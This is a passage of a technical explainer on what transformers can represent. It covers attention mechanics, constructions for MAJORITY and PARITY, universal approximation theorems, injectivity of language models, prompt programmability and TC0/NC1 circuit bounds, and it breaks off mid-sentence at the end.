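# What transformers can represent, and what that tells us about trained models

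## What does it mean for a transformer to compute a function of its whole context?

A transformer is a neural network that makes a prediction from a sequence of symbols. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe it as the critical component of essentially all large language models now in use. A large language model predicts the next piece of text, appends it to the text so far, and runs again. Its context is everything it can read when it makes one prediction. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the context to a single prediction.

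After training, a transformer's weights stay fixed, so a forward pass is an ordinary mathematical function that maps a context to a probability for each possible next symbol. The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes from a later step, which samples from those probabilities. A fast-growing body of theory concerns which functions of the context a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights. Its theorems help us understand what models could do and what may be happening inside them, but proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them.

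### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words in deployed models and usually single symbols such as 0 and 1 in the theory. The input layer gives each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the network's width. This vector is the sum of two parts, one that depends on which token it is and another, the positional encoding, that depends on the token's position. Attention without a mask treats the context as an unordered collection, so the positional encoding is needed to represent order.

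The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time.

In the attention part, three weight matrices turn the vector at each position *i* into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* together determine how much of the value at *j* goes to *i*:

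score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m, where *m* is the number of entries in a key

weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …)

result: cᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …

The softmax formula in the middle line turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of values. This is called soft attention. Theorists often instead study hard attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. Each attention head has its own set of the three matrices, and a layer usually has several heads working in parallel.

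The feed-forward part computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ from the vector x at a position, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there, so earlier information stays available unless a layer cancels it. Real models also rescale their vectors, which is called layer normalization. Many proofs leave this step out, but Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that how one models it can drastically change what the architecture can compute.

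Language models add a causal mask, which sets the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever *j* comes after *i*. Since exp(−∞) = 0, no position receives anything from later ones. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

### How every token reaches the last position

The last position has no later tokens to exclude, so the mask costs it nothing. A single attention head can bring it something from every token in the context. Take the input 1 0 1 1 0 and the question whether ones outnumber zeros, a problem known as MAJORITY. Suppose one entry of each token's vector holds the bit itself. Set the query and key matrices to zero. Every score is then 0, every exponential is 1, and each of the five positions gets weight 1/5. If the value matrix copies the bit, the head delivers

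(1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.6

to the last position. The output layer compares 0.6 with 0.5, and the answer is yes. The same head also computes an average at every earlier position, but under the mask each of those covers only the tokens so far: 1, then 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75.

A tie such as 1 0 1 0 averages to exactly 0.5, and the answer should be no. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives this one-layer construction and handles ties by subtracting a further 1/(2n) for an input of length *n*. That works for even lengths but is slightly too much for odd ones. With three 1s in five positions, for example, 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 is zero when it should be positive. Subtracting 1/(4n) instead works for both.

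Attention computes averages rather than sums, so constructions usually store a count C as C/n. Changing one input bit then changes the stored number by 1/n, which is 0.2 for the five tokens here and 0.001 for a thousand tokens. Theorems therefore have to state the network's precision, the number of bits used for each stored number.

A single layer can combine information from different tokens only in a limited way. In the first layer, the last position's attention score for token *j*, and token *j*'s value, depend only on token *j*, its position, the last token and the input's length. The other tokens affect token *j*'s weight only through the softmax denominator. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that, when the last bit is fixed, every number a head outputs is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits. The feed-forward part may combine these sums in complicated ways, but the number of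 sums stays fixed however long the input gets. They also note that the causal mask makes no difference with one layer, because nothing uses what is computed at the other positions.

A second layer does use it. Consider the context b d a b c a, and suppose the model should find the earlier "a" and copy the token that followed it. In layer 1, each position copies in the token just before it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into weights, gives several ways to do this. The fourth position now holds "b, preceded by a". In layer 2, the query at the last position, built from its own token "a", matches the key of the position whose predecessor was "a", and the head retrieves "b". Layer 2 could search for the pair "b, preceded by a" only after layer 1 had formed it, because no input vector contained it. Researchers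 call this circuit an induction head.

In general, after one layer a position's vector can depend on every token up to that position, and the next layer computes its scores and averages from those vectors rather than from raw tokens. Information can also move in stages, for example from position 2 to position 7 and then to the last position, with some processing at each stage. Each vector holds only *d* numbers of limited precision, so the last position's vector can depend on a token without preserving all the information about it.

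### Five test problems

Most of the theory uses small artificial problems, because we can define the correct answer exactly for inputs of every length. Five of these problems come up repeatedly.

| Problem | Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Do the ones outnumber the zeros? | 1 0 1 1 0 | yes |
| PARITY | Is the number of ones odd? | 1 0 1 1 0 | yes |
| INDEX | Which token stands at the position that the input names? | c a d b 3 | d |
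| k-hop lookup | Go to the previous occurrence of the current token, step to the token after it, and do this k times. Which token is there? | b d a b c a | b for k = 1, d for k = 2 |
| Permutation tracking | What order are the objects in after a series of swaps? | A B C; swap places 1 and 2; swap places 2 and 3 | B C A |

INDEX uses attention in the opposite way from MAJORITY, since all the weight should go to one position. One recipe collected by Yang and colleagues gives position *j* a score of 2qj − j², where *q* is the position asked for. The score is largest at j = q. For the example in the table, q = 3 and the five positions score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Hard attention picks position 3. Softmax gives position 3 only 56 percent of the weight, so the retrieved value mixes "d" with its neighbors. Multiplying all scores by ten, which larger model weights can do, raises the share to 99.99 percent.

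The k-hop problem chains such retrievals, with each one depending on where the previous one ended. Permutation tracking is a case of state tracking, in which something changes step by step. The order of the steps matters. Doing the table's two swaps in the opposite order gives C A B instead, so counting swaps is not enough. With only two objects, counting would be enough, because an even number of swaps restores the original order, and the problem reduces to PARITY.

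PARITY and MAJORITY both depend only on the number of ones in the input. Changing a single bit always flips the answer to PARITY, but it changes the answer to MAJORITY only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. In practice, transformers perform very differently on the two problems.

### Representable, learnable, and actually run

"Transformers can compute PARITY" could mean three things, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant. It could mean that some setting of a given architecture's weights computes the function, which makes the function representable (many papers say "expressible"). It could mean that training with feasible amounts of data and computing power finds such weights, which makes the function learnable. Or it could mean that a particular trained model computes the function by a particular method.

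Transformers can represent PARITY. Such claims are usually proved by construction, which means writing down the weights. Chiang and Cholak (2022) did this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, using two layers and no causal mask. They put an extra token at position 0, so the input 1 0 1 1 0 fills positions 1 to 5 and the length *n* is 6. Layer 1 contains the averaging head from the MAJORITY example, which gives every position the fraction k/n, where *k* is the number of ones (here, 3/6). Each position also has its own number *i*, stored as i/n. The feed-forward part compares the two fractions and writes 1/n where i = k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position 3 regardless of the bit there.

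Layer 2 then computes whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The network subtracts the second head's average from the first's, and a positive difference means that *k* is odd. This step needs a second layer because the mark doesn't exist until the first layer has counted. Kozachinskiy and colleagues have since proved that one layer is not enough.

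In these theorems, a transformer "computes" a function if it gives the right answer for every input, even by a tiny margin. In the example above, with the construction's one free constant set to 1, the output probability for "odd" is about 0.51. For a string of 999 bits, the final difference is a few millionths at most. Chiang and Cholak show that layer normalization can fix the low confidence if it omits the small constant that every practical implementation includes for numerical stability.

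A transformer may fail to learn a function that it can represent. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their construction, and tried many other settings, but none of the models learned PARITY. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 training examples and five random starts for each combination. They counted a problem as solved at a given length if accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, reached 90 percent. The models reached this threshold on MAJORITY, but on PARITY they failed to fit even their training data, which suggests that the problem was optimization rather than generalization. The cause seems to be how strongly PARITY's output depends on every bit.

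Training can make some progress at shorter lengths, which raises the question of what the resulting model does. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language whose compiler turns programs into transformer weights, and gives more than one program for PARITY. A sequential program processes one position of the string per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1. Another, "Sum + Modulo", gets the number of ones with a single attention head, then uses the feed-forward part to decide whether that number is odd, with a separate rule for each possible count.

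These methods give the same answers on short strings but different answers on longer ones, so longer strings can be used to tell them apart. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. A sequential program that refers to neighbors by relative position works at any length, given enough layers. Rules for individual counts work on longer strings only if the number of ones stays within the range seen in training. The trained models generalized to some degree to longer strings, but not to strings with more ones than they had seen in training, even though transformers with enough layers that share their weights can in principle represent the sequential program. This result counts heavily against the sequential program, but the evidence is behavioral, and a different method that fails on the same strings would have produced the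 same results.

This probably doesn't contradict the finding that models cannot even fit PARITY, since strings of 20 bits are short next to strings of 256, and the architectures also differ. But it does mean that the claim "transformers can't learn PARITY" is incomplete unless it specifies a string length.

### One input length, or all of them

The program "Sum + Modulo" computes PARITY in one layer, but only up to some maximum input length, because its feed-forward part needs a rule for every count that can occur. A larger maximum requires a larger network. This is consistent with the proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that no one-layer transformer computes PARITY, because their theorem is about a single transformer of fixed size that must handle inputs of every length.

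Without that requirement, the claim that a transformer can represent a function can be almost empty. Yang and colleagues show how to write any yes-or-no function of *m* bits into one feed-forward layer by listing all 2^m possible inputs with their answers. This takes 32 hidden units for five bits and more than 10^30 for a hundred. If width can grow with the input, attention can collect the whole context at one position, and a feed-forward layer can look up the answer in such a table. We therefore learn almost nothing about transformers from the fact that some transformer computes a given function at length 100. Universal approximation theorems need to be read with this in mind. When one network of fixed size handles every length, as the averaging head does for MAJORITY, it cannot be using such a table. Altabaa and colleagues describe the architecture in this case as natively representing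 the structure of the problem.

A construction can also depend on input length outside its weights. Chiang and Cholak use the same matrices for all lengths, but their positional encoding *i/n* changes with the length *n*, so the third token gets 3/6 in one input and 3/1000 in another. When a model generates text, *n* is not available in advance, and under a causal mask most positions never receive it. The construction also needs the total number of ones at every position, but under the mask only the last position can have it.

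Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed the dependence on *n* but needed a third layer. They make any desired number f(n) available at every position by setting the positional encoding to p(1) = f(1) and p(i) = i·f(i) − (i−1)·f(i−1) for i > 1. When a head averages p(1) to p(n), the intermediate terms cancel and the average is exactly f(n).

The trick also lets a positional encoding supply values of f that are hard, or even impossible, to compute. For example, if f(n) is 1 when the *n*th computer program eventually halts and 0 otherwise, a one-layer transformer "solves" a problem that no algorithm can solve. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how hard it is to compute anything in a construction that varies with length. The 2025 construction gave no bound on how fast its encoding grows, and it works only without a causal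 mask. The four-layer version by Kozachinskiy and colleagues works with or without the mask, and its positional encoding does not depend on *n* and grows no faster than a polynomial. It uses soft attention and no layer normalization.

Real models have finite context windows, so none faces inputs of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta, who mention 256,000 tokens as an example, treat unbounded length as a useful abstraction, much as one does for simple automata. It is useful because a lookup table for inputs of 256,000 bits is as impossible in practice as an infinite one. But a proof that no fixed transformer handles all lengths doesn't rule out a model of ordinary size that succeeds at every length anyone will try. To know whether such a model is likely, one has to look at how fast the required size grows with input length.

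The experimental counterpart is length generalization, meaning success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Altabaa and colleagues trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, using nine kinds of positional encoding and three model sizes. At least one trained model stayed above the 90 percent threshold up to size 256 on MAJORITY, but none did on PARITY.

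## Can a transformer represent any function of its context?

For contexts of a fixed length it can, provided the network may grow as large as the function requires. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, were the first to prove a theorem to this effect. It concerns functions that take *n* vectors of *d* numbers each and return another *n* vectors, one for every position. The length *n* stays fixed, every input number lies in a bounded range such as 0 to 1, and the function *f* is continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. For any such *f* and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a transformer *g* with

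( ∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ᵖ dX )^(1/p) ≤ ε

where X runs over all allowed inputs and *p* is any fixed number from 1 upwards. The integral adds up the error over the whole input range, so *g* may still be far off in a small part of it.

Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden feed-forward units, whatever the input length, and only the depth has to grow. The theorem also requires trainable positional encodings, because without them, reordering the inputs just reorders the outputs in the same way. The proof leaves out layer normalization and the causal mask.

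Requiring the function to be continuous excludes very little when the input is text. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of separate input points, and a continuous function can take any value at each of them.

### Giving every context its own number

Yun and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". A function may have different outputs at the word "I" in each. But a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it treats both occurrences of "I" identically until attention has added information about the other words. The proof therefore uses attention to compute a *contextual mapping*, which gives each token a number that no other token has, in that sequence or any other. Averaging the tokens isn't enough, because changes to two words can cancel out, as in 0.2 + 0.6 and 0.3 + 0.5.

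The construction starts with feed-forward layers that round every input number down to a multiple of a small step δ. This cuts the input space into cubes of side δ. Since *f* is continuous, it hardly varies within a small cube, so treating it as constant there introduces only a small error.

Attention layers then build the contextual mapping. Two hard-attention heads can add (largest − smallest)/δ to every token that has one particular value, with the largest and smallest taken over the whole sequence, and leave all other tokens unchanged. The proof applies one such layer for each possible value, from lowest to highest. For example, if δ = 1/4 and the input is two tokens of one number each, (0.25, 0.5), the first token rises by 4 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 1 to 1.25. The second then rises by 4 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 3 to 3.5. A last attention layer adds 1/δ³ = 64 times the largest number to both tokens.

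| Input | After the shifts | After the last attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 | 1.25, 3.5 | 225.25, 227.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 2.25, 6.75 | 434.25, 438.75 |
| 0.5, 0.75 | 1.5, 3.75 | 241.5, 243.75 |

The token 0.25 becomes 225.25 when it is beside 0.5 and 434.25 when it is beside 0.75, so its value now identifies its neighbor. Additional feed-forward layers then act as a lookup table, mapping each of these values to the output that *f* requires there. Finally, the proof replaces hard attention with softmax attention, which introduces a small error.

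Yun and colleagues point out that the theorem would also hold with any other component that can compute a contextual mapping, so it can't explain why attention in particular works so well. They also doubt that real models, with their fixed depth, compute exact contextual mappings. In one experiment, they replaced attention layers in BERT, a twelve-layer language model, with convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens. Replacing the first one or two layers improved performance, but replacing more hurt it.

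This construction needs about (1/δ)^d attention layers, far more than any practical model has. Kim and colleagues (2023) reduced the number to 2*n*. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, reduced it to one layer with a single head of size 1, with one feed-forward layer before it and one after. Earlier proofs had used softmax only to approximate hard attention, and Kajitsuka and Sato show that one layer of hard attention can never produce a contextual mapping. Softmax does better because it never ignores a token completely. Suppose a head maps each token to a number and uses that number as both score and value. For the pairs (0, 12) and (6, 12), hard attention returns 12 both times, while softmax returns about 11.9999 and 11.985. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that two different sets of numbers always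 give different results if the numbers are far enough apart, and they extend the result to masked attention.

The differences can be extremely small, though. The gap that the proof guarantees between two contexts shrinks faster than exp(−v⁴), where *v* is the number of different tokens in the data. With a thousand different tokens, being sure of detecting this gap would take more than a trillion bits per number. Actual gaps may be much larger, but the theorem relies on exact arithmetic. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) shows that with the rounded arithmetic of real computers, transformers can still represent every function for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, if the sequence length is bounded, but not if sequences may become long.

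Kajitsuka and Sato also trained their simplified one-layer model to label words in CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset. After 800 passes through the data, it had memorized the labels with 98.7 percent accuracy. Versions with three and six layers learned much faster, and Kajitsuka and Sato conjecture that the benefit of depth here is faster training.

### What arbitrary functions cost

Universal approximation takes a very large network because the network has to store the table of answers. The construction by Yun and colleagues uses on the order of n·(1/δ)^(dn) layers. For ten tokens (n = 10) of a single number each (d = 1), rounded to steps of δ = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ layers. They show that the number of weights can't grow more slowly in the worst case, since a function that is only required to be continuous can have an unrelated value in every cube. The one-layer version by Kajitsuka and Sato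 needs less attention but still has to store the table. To memorize *N* sequences of length *n*, it uses about 2dnN weights, nearly all of them in the feed-forward part.

A counting argument shows that a transformer of fixed size and precision cannot represent every function of its context, however it is constructed. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, and a yes-or-no function can assign either answer to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 trillion) possible settings, and each setting computes one function. Since 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion, there are more functions of 44 bits than settings of the model, which can represent fewer than one in 2^(1.5 trillion) of them. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so 44 bits amount to less than three tokens of text. Doubling the number of weights raises this limit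 by one bit.

The same count applies to any computer program that fits into two terabytes, not just to transformers. We also can't use it to identify a specific function that the model fails to represent. Almost all of the missing functions are patternless tables that nobody could write down either. PARITY has a one-line description, and showing whether a transformer can represent it requires a different kind of argument.

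### Keeping the context versus computing with it

A contextual mapping needs a different value for every context, and ordinary language models seem to meet this requirement under mild conditions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models with a causal mask, a finite context window and smooth activation functions (GELU qualifies, ReLU doesn't). If the initial weights are drawn from any continuous distribution and the model is trained with finitely many steps of gradient descent, each with a step size between 0 and 1, then with probability one the map from contexts to last-position vectors is injective, meaning that no two different contexts produce the same vector.

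This is because, for any two different contexts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two contexts by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. A finite window allows only finitely many pairs of contexts, so the weights that give any pair the same final vector still have zero volume, and a random draw has zero probability of picking them. Training misses them too, because a gradient step can't collapse a region with volume onto a set with none.

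Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared around 5 billion pairs, and found no two final vectors within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended each token in the vocabulary in turn. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, with no collisions. They also found no collisions when they reduced the weights of several models to 4 bits.

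These tests suggest that collisions between ordinary texts are very unlikely. But the theorem can't be literally true of a real model with a long context window, because a computer stores each number in finitely many bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 gives more possible sequences of 3,900 tokens than that, so some sequences must share a final vector.

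Recovering the text is a further problem. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers it exactly. Working from left to right, the algorithm tries vocabulary tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches. It needs the vectors at all positions, and the paper leaves efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice, and recovery from the last vector does not yet meet that standard.

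Even if a model preserved its context perfectly, it might not be able to compute every function of it. For example, the bits 10110 can be encoded as the binary fraction 0.10110, or 0.6875, which preserves the whole string. But if we go through all 32 five-bit strings in increasing order, the value of PARITY switches 21 times. A single feed-forward layer that computes PARITY from this number needs roughly one hidden unit per switch, and for 100 bits there are more than 10²⁹ switches.

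The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also holds before training, so a model with random weights gives different contexts different vectors even though it can't answer questions about them. Injectivity supplies the addresses in the construction of Yun and colleagues, but the table takes up almost all of that construction. An injective model can also give many contexts the same answer, because its output layer can map different vectors to the same token.

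### What a prompt can do when the weights are fixed

A model's weights can't contain every function, but the context can describe the function to compute. One way is to show examples. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the context, without any change to the weights, and Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, proved a universal approximation theorem for it. The context contains *N* inputs with noisy values of an unknown function *f*, followed by a new input. A single transformer, whose weights depend only on the class of functions that *f* comes from, has to predict the value of *f* there. If the functions in the class don't oscillate too strongly, its average squared error is at most of the order of

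1/√N + k/L + (log M)/k

up to logarithmic factors. Here *L* is the number of layers, *k* is a number of built-in features, and *M* measures how many functions and inputs one needs in order to approximate all the others in the class.

The *k* features are fixed functions of the input, each close to a step function along some direction. Li and colleagues show that a weighted sum of these features can approximate any function in the class, with weights whose total size stays small. The transformer's layers estimate these weights step by step by solving a regression problem on the examples (the Lasso, which penalizes large weights). Earlier constructions, most of which imitated gradient descent, handled mainly linear functions.

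For a fixed number of examples, the theorem of Yun and colleagues covers any continuous rule that turns examples into a prediction, but it requires an impractically large depth. The construction of Li and colleagues needs a depth that grows only with log *M* and the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many layers and examples. But their attention uses a logistic function instead of softmax, so the result doesn't apply directly to standard models.

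A prompt can contain a program instead of examples. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single fixed-size transformer that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt lists instructions for a simple machine with two tapes: move left or right, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction depending on whether the current cell contains 0 or 1, and halt. The transformer writes down each step as it executes the program, and uses attention over this record to work out the machine's current state. A computation of *t* steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of t·log t written tokens. The transformer needs these written steps because one forward pass of a fixed-size network can't carry out an arbitrarily long computation.

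Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand for this purpose. Their theorem shows that a fully programmable transformer exists, but not whether a given transformer is programmable. Some aren't. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for one-layer transformers with fixed weights, there are small datasets that no prompt can make them reproduce, however many trainable tokens it has.

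Large trained models do seem to be programmable in this sense. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a system prompt that makes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal machine, one that can simulate any other computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same for a Llama 4 model, using a machine with 1,857 rules. Their machine reads two symbols from the front of a string, appends one or two symbols at the end, and moves forward one symbol. An outer loop slides the model's context window along the string, which may grow without limit.

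At each step, the model only has to look up one of 1,857 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues got even randomly initialized networks to do this, after training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the machine's symbols into inputs that produce the right outputs. They conclude that training makes models easier to program rather than more expressive. That seems right for universality in this sense, but the result also shows that universality requires little of a forward pass. Most of the computational power comes from the repetition and the unlimited memory, and running an everyday program this way would take a vast number of model calls.

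There is a limit to what prompts can bring about, and it again comes from counting. A model that always chooses its most probable next token turns each prompt into exactly one output, so it can't produce more different outputs than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of *v* tokens, prompts of length *m* can elicit at most one in v¹⁰ of the sequences of length m + 10. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a paper that the machine learning conference ICML lists as *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*, extend this to soft prompts, which consist of *m* freely chosen vectors instead of tokens. If all the numbers stay within a radius *r* and the model can't distinguish numbers closer than ε, such prompts can elicit at most

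(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. The length up to which every sequence might be reachable therefore grows at most in proportion to *m*. Beyond it, each additional token divides the maximum reachable share by *v*.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on models from four families with up to 3 billion weights. They froze each model and optimized between one and five prompt vectors to make it generate a given text exactly. Success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, that length grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of vectors. The models could be made to generate longer texts when the texts were passages from books rather than random tokens, probably because a model can predict part of a book passage unaided. The simplest version of the bound allowed outputs 8 to 20 times as long as those they achieved, and a refined version allowed outputs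 5 to 11 times as long. Some of that gap may come from the optimization, which can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

They also derive a limit for prompts of any length, under the stronger assumption that a model can't distinguish two prompts if the distributions of their token vectors are close enough. They connect this limit to an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. The connection is weak because the prompt length at which the limit begins to rule anything out grows exponentially with the network's width, and is astronomically large for a width of several hundred. The copying failures more likely come from what the models learned in training.

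The results of Qiu and Meyer are compatible, partly because Qiu and colleagues let the precision grow slowly with the length of the input and the computation, while Meyer and colleagues keep it fixed. The counting limit also applies to any prompted transformer, including the universal one, which has an alphabet of 23 tokens. A short prompt can make the universal transformer print the first million digits of π, because a short program computes them. For almost every other string of a million digits, the prompt must be more than 730,000 tokens long.

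## What can a transformer of fixed size not compute in one forward pass?

A counting argument shows that a transformer of fixed size can compute almost none of the functions of a long context, but it doesn't identify a specific function that the transformer can't compute. To find one, theorists compare the transformer with a Boolean circuit, a simpler model of parallel computation whose limits they understand better.

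### Circuits and three classes of problems

A circuit consists of logic gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires, and the last gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer. If each gate computes its bit as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures how long the computation takes, however many gates run in parallel. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. In the three classes below, the size can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

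AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at constant depth (the same depth for every *n*). Each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. These circuits can add or compare two long numbers, but they can't compute MAJORITY or PARITY.

TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With some extra constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least *k* of *n* bits are 1, for any *k*. This makes PARITY easy to compute. For five bits, the circuit tests whether at least one bit is 1, at least two are, and so on. It combines these results to test whether exactly one, exactly three or exactly five bits are 1, and takes the OR of those three tests. TC0 circuits can also multiply and divide long numbers, and add up *n* numbers at once.

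In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log *n*. A circuit therefore has to combine its input bits through a tree of gates. PARITY of 1,024 bits, for example, takes ten levels of pairwise comparison. NC1 contains all of TC0, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace any majority gate. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

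### Turning a transformer into a circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every problem that a transformer with constant depth and logarithmic precision can solve is in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that each number has c·log₂ n bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens and *c* is a constant. This is about enough to store a position or a count. For a million tokens, log₂ n is only about 20.

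The proof replaces the transformer's parts with circuits one at a time. Most parts take only one or two vectors as input. The feed-forward part takes one, and an attention score depends on two. At c·log₂ n bits per number, two vectors of width *d* contain 2dc·log₂ n bits, so a table with an entry for every possible pair has 2^(2dc·log₂ n) = n^(2dc) rows. That is enormous for a realistic width, but it is a fixed power of *n*, and AND and OR gates can look up a row at constant depth. Only attention combines numbers from all *n* positions, when it adds up the exponentials and the weighted values. Majority gates can do these sums at constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and *L* layers are only *L* times as deep.

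Theorists usually also require *uniformity*, meaning that a simple algorithm can produce the circuit for each input length. Otherwise, a designer could build the answer to an undecidable question into each circuit, just as a positional encoding can supply answers to the halting problem. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how successive papers extended the TC0 bound from hard to soft attention and to stricter kinds of uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal established the strict version in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), showing that an algorithm can determine the connections between the circuit's parts in time proportional to log *n*.

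Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the result to precision that grows polynomially with *n*, so rounding isn't the cause of the limit. Lookup tables would be exponentially large at that precision, so Chiang uses TC0 circuits for arithmetic and computes exponentials from the first terms of their power series. Adding *n* floating-point numbers is the difficult step, because they can differ so much in size that writing out the exact sum would take exponentially many bits. Chiang groups numbers of similar size into blocks, adds exactly within each block, and shows that only the two largest block totals can affect the rounded result.

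Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers are designed so that hardware can process all positions at once, and TC0 is roughly what parallel hardware can compute in constant time. They expect similar limits in other architectures that are parallel enough to train at the same scale. State-space models such as Mamba also fall within TC0.

### Tracking five objects

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, meaning that the problem is in NC1 and that simple constant-depth circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it.

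The translation turns logic into shuffling. Let σ be the move that shifts every object one place to the right, with the last one going to the front. Let τ send the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, in 5 to 4, in 4 to 2, and in 2 to 1. Now do σ, do τ, undo σ and undo τ:

A B C D E → E A B C D → A C E D B → C E D B A → D C A E B

Suppose we apply σ and its inverse only if an input bit *x* is 1, and τ and its inverse only if a bit *y* is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel and the objects keep their order. The order changes only if both bits are 1, so this list of four moves computes "x AND y". The change is again a cycle through all five places, so after some renumbering the list can serve as σ or τ in a longer list. NOT takes one additional move. Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes a list of about n^(2c)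 moves, which is polynomial in n.

If a transformer with constant depth and logarithmic precision could track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of moves, every NC1 problem would be in TC0. So no such transformer can do it if TC0 ≠ NC1. The reduction from other NC1 problems doesn't work with fewer objects, because repeatedly nesting the pattern "do A, do B, undo A, undo B" eventually leaves everything in place. This takes two levels of nesting for three objects and three levels for four. Groups of moves with this property are called *solvable*, and the group of all permutations of five objects is not solvable.

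Under the same assumption, a transformer of fixed size can't solve other NC1-complete problems in one forward pass either. Chiang's example is evaluating Boolean formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check whether the brackets match, but no single transformer can determine whether such formulas are true at every length. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) proves NC1-completeness for a picture puzzle in which the solver has to trace five repeatedly crossing lines from their starts.

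The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 still seems to be open, despite the AI-generated proofs about circuits that appeared in autumn 2026. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a paper from November, relies on it as the standard conjecture. Two results from the same month sound close but concern different questions:

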